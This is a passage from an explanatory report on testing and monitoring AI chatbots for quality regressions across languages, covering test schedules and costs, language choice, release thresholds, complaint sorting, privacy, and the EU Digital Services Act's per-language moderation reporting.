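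Native speakers make mistakes and disagree too. Some volunteers labelled whole pages as one language when the pages contained several. Annotators disagreed about the language of 2,137 lines, and over half of these disagreements were about which kind of Arabic it was. A developer that recruits an Arabic speaker therefore has to decide whether it wants someone who can judge Egyptian Arabic, the formal standard language or both.

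### A minimum programme

A reasonable programme would run cheap tests after every change and save expensive ones for major releases. Changes to serving software, quantization, default settings and built-in instructions all need testing, because several of the known faults did not involve a new model.

| When | Tests | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | Encoding round trip, script check, 200 fixed prompts per language | All supported languages |
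| Major release | Longer exams, 5,000 harmless requests and a set of harmful ones per language, long conversations and tool calls | All supported languages |
| Major release | Blind comparison of 150 pairs of replies by two native speakers | About 20, with some changing each time |
| All the time | Alarm rates and complaints by language, version and server | All languages in use |

**Cost.** Suppose a company supports 50 languages, its model costs $10 per million tokens, and replies average 500 tokens. Running 200 prompts in each language then costs $50 per change. Running the 5,000 harmless requests in each language, at 300 tokens a reply, adds $750 per major release. Human review costs much more. If two readers in each of 20 languages review 150 pairs each, at three minutes a pair, the work takes 300 hours, or $12,000 at $40 an hour. Writing good prompts in 50 languages is also expensive,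 but that is mostly a one-off cost. These figures are rough and leave out staff time for investigating alarms. Still, cost doesn't seem a good reason for a large developer to skip the automated tests.

**Choosing languages.** Monitoring can start with the languages that have the most users, but it should also include small languages in which the model is already fragile. It should cover every script the product supports and languages that take many tokens, such as Amharic. One language can't represent all others with the same script, because a change can harm Vietnamese without harming French. Widely used languages may need separate tests for regional varieties, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese. Some prompts should mix languages or use informal spelling, such as Hindi in Latin letters, because many people write that way.

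A failed round-trip test should stop a release automatically, because the cause is rarely harmless. For other tests, the company should set a limit for each language in advance, such as a five-point drop confirmed on fresh prompts. It should also name someone outside the product team who can enforce that limit. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date may release the update even if it performs worse in a language such as Thai.

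Deciding whether to release an update is hard when it helps 48 languages and harms two. Holding it back would deprive most users of a better model. The company could keep the old version for the two languages, but running both versions costs more, and people who switch languages may get inconsistent answers. If the update also fixes a dangerous security flaw, it may be better to accept a temporary regression and tell users about it.

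**Sorting complaints.** Each complaint needs two labels, one for the language it is written in and one for the language of the faulty conversation. The user who complained about Pulse wrote in English about a problem with Korean updates, so sorting by the language of the complaint would have filed it under English. Complaints are often too short for software to identify their language reliably, so a menu where users select the affected language would help. The company can then compare complaints per active user with the usual rate for that language, so that ten complaints about Kazakh aren't overlooked among thousands about English.

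Fixed prompts protect privacy because they involve no private conversations, so monitoring should rely on them as far as possible. For live monitoring, a program can check replies as they pass through the server and store only counts. Even a count could reveal something about individuals if, for example, it covers the only three Kazakh speakers on a server. A person's language can also hint at their origin. Human reviewers should read only test replies or conversations that users have agreed to share.

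### What the EU requires platforms to report

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to publish accuracy figures for their content moderation, broken down by language.

Since February 2024, online intermediaries other than small firms have had to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break these figures down by each official EU language under Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They must also report how many moderators they have for each language and those moderators' language skills.

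*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies the format in which platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system every six months. A German video with English subtitles counts under the language of the illegal part, or under both languages if both parts are illegal. Moderators count for a language if they understand it at level B2, roughly upper intermediate. That may be enough to recognise a threat, but judging whether a chatbot sounds natural takes a better command of the language.

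These rules don't yet give users of chatbots much information. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, but the duty to report by language applies only to very large platforms. OpenAI will have other duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing risks to elections, minors and users' health.

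It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations don't involve a web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its risk assessment. Outside researchers will be able to request data to study these risks, which could include failures in particular languages if they contribute to a serious public harm.

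Even if the duty to report by language applied to ChatGPT, it would not reveal most regressions. A company could report excellent moderation in German while its chatbot's German answers got worse. The breakdown also covers only official EU languages, which leaves out Korean, Thai, Arabic and many others. Short faults may also barely change a six-month average. If a German filter's recall fell by 20 points for eight days, the average would drop by only about 0.9 points, assuming steady traffic.

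The format would still be a useful template for reports on chatbot quality. Platforms have to publish their figures in a standard machine-readable form and keep them public for at least five years. With similar figures for chatbots, outsiders could compare a model's German with its German six months earlier.
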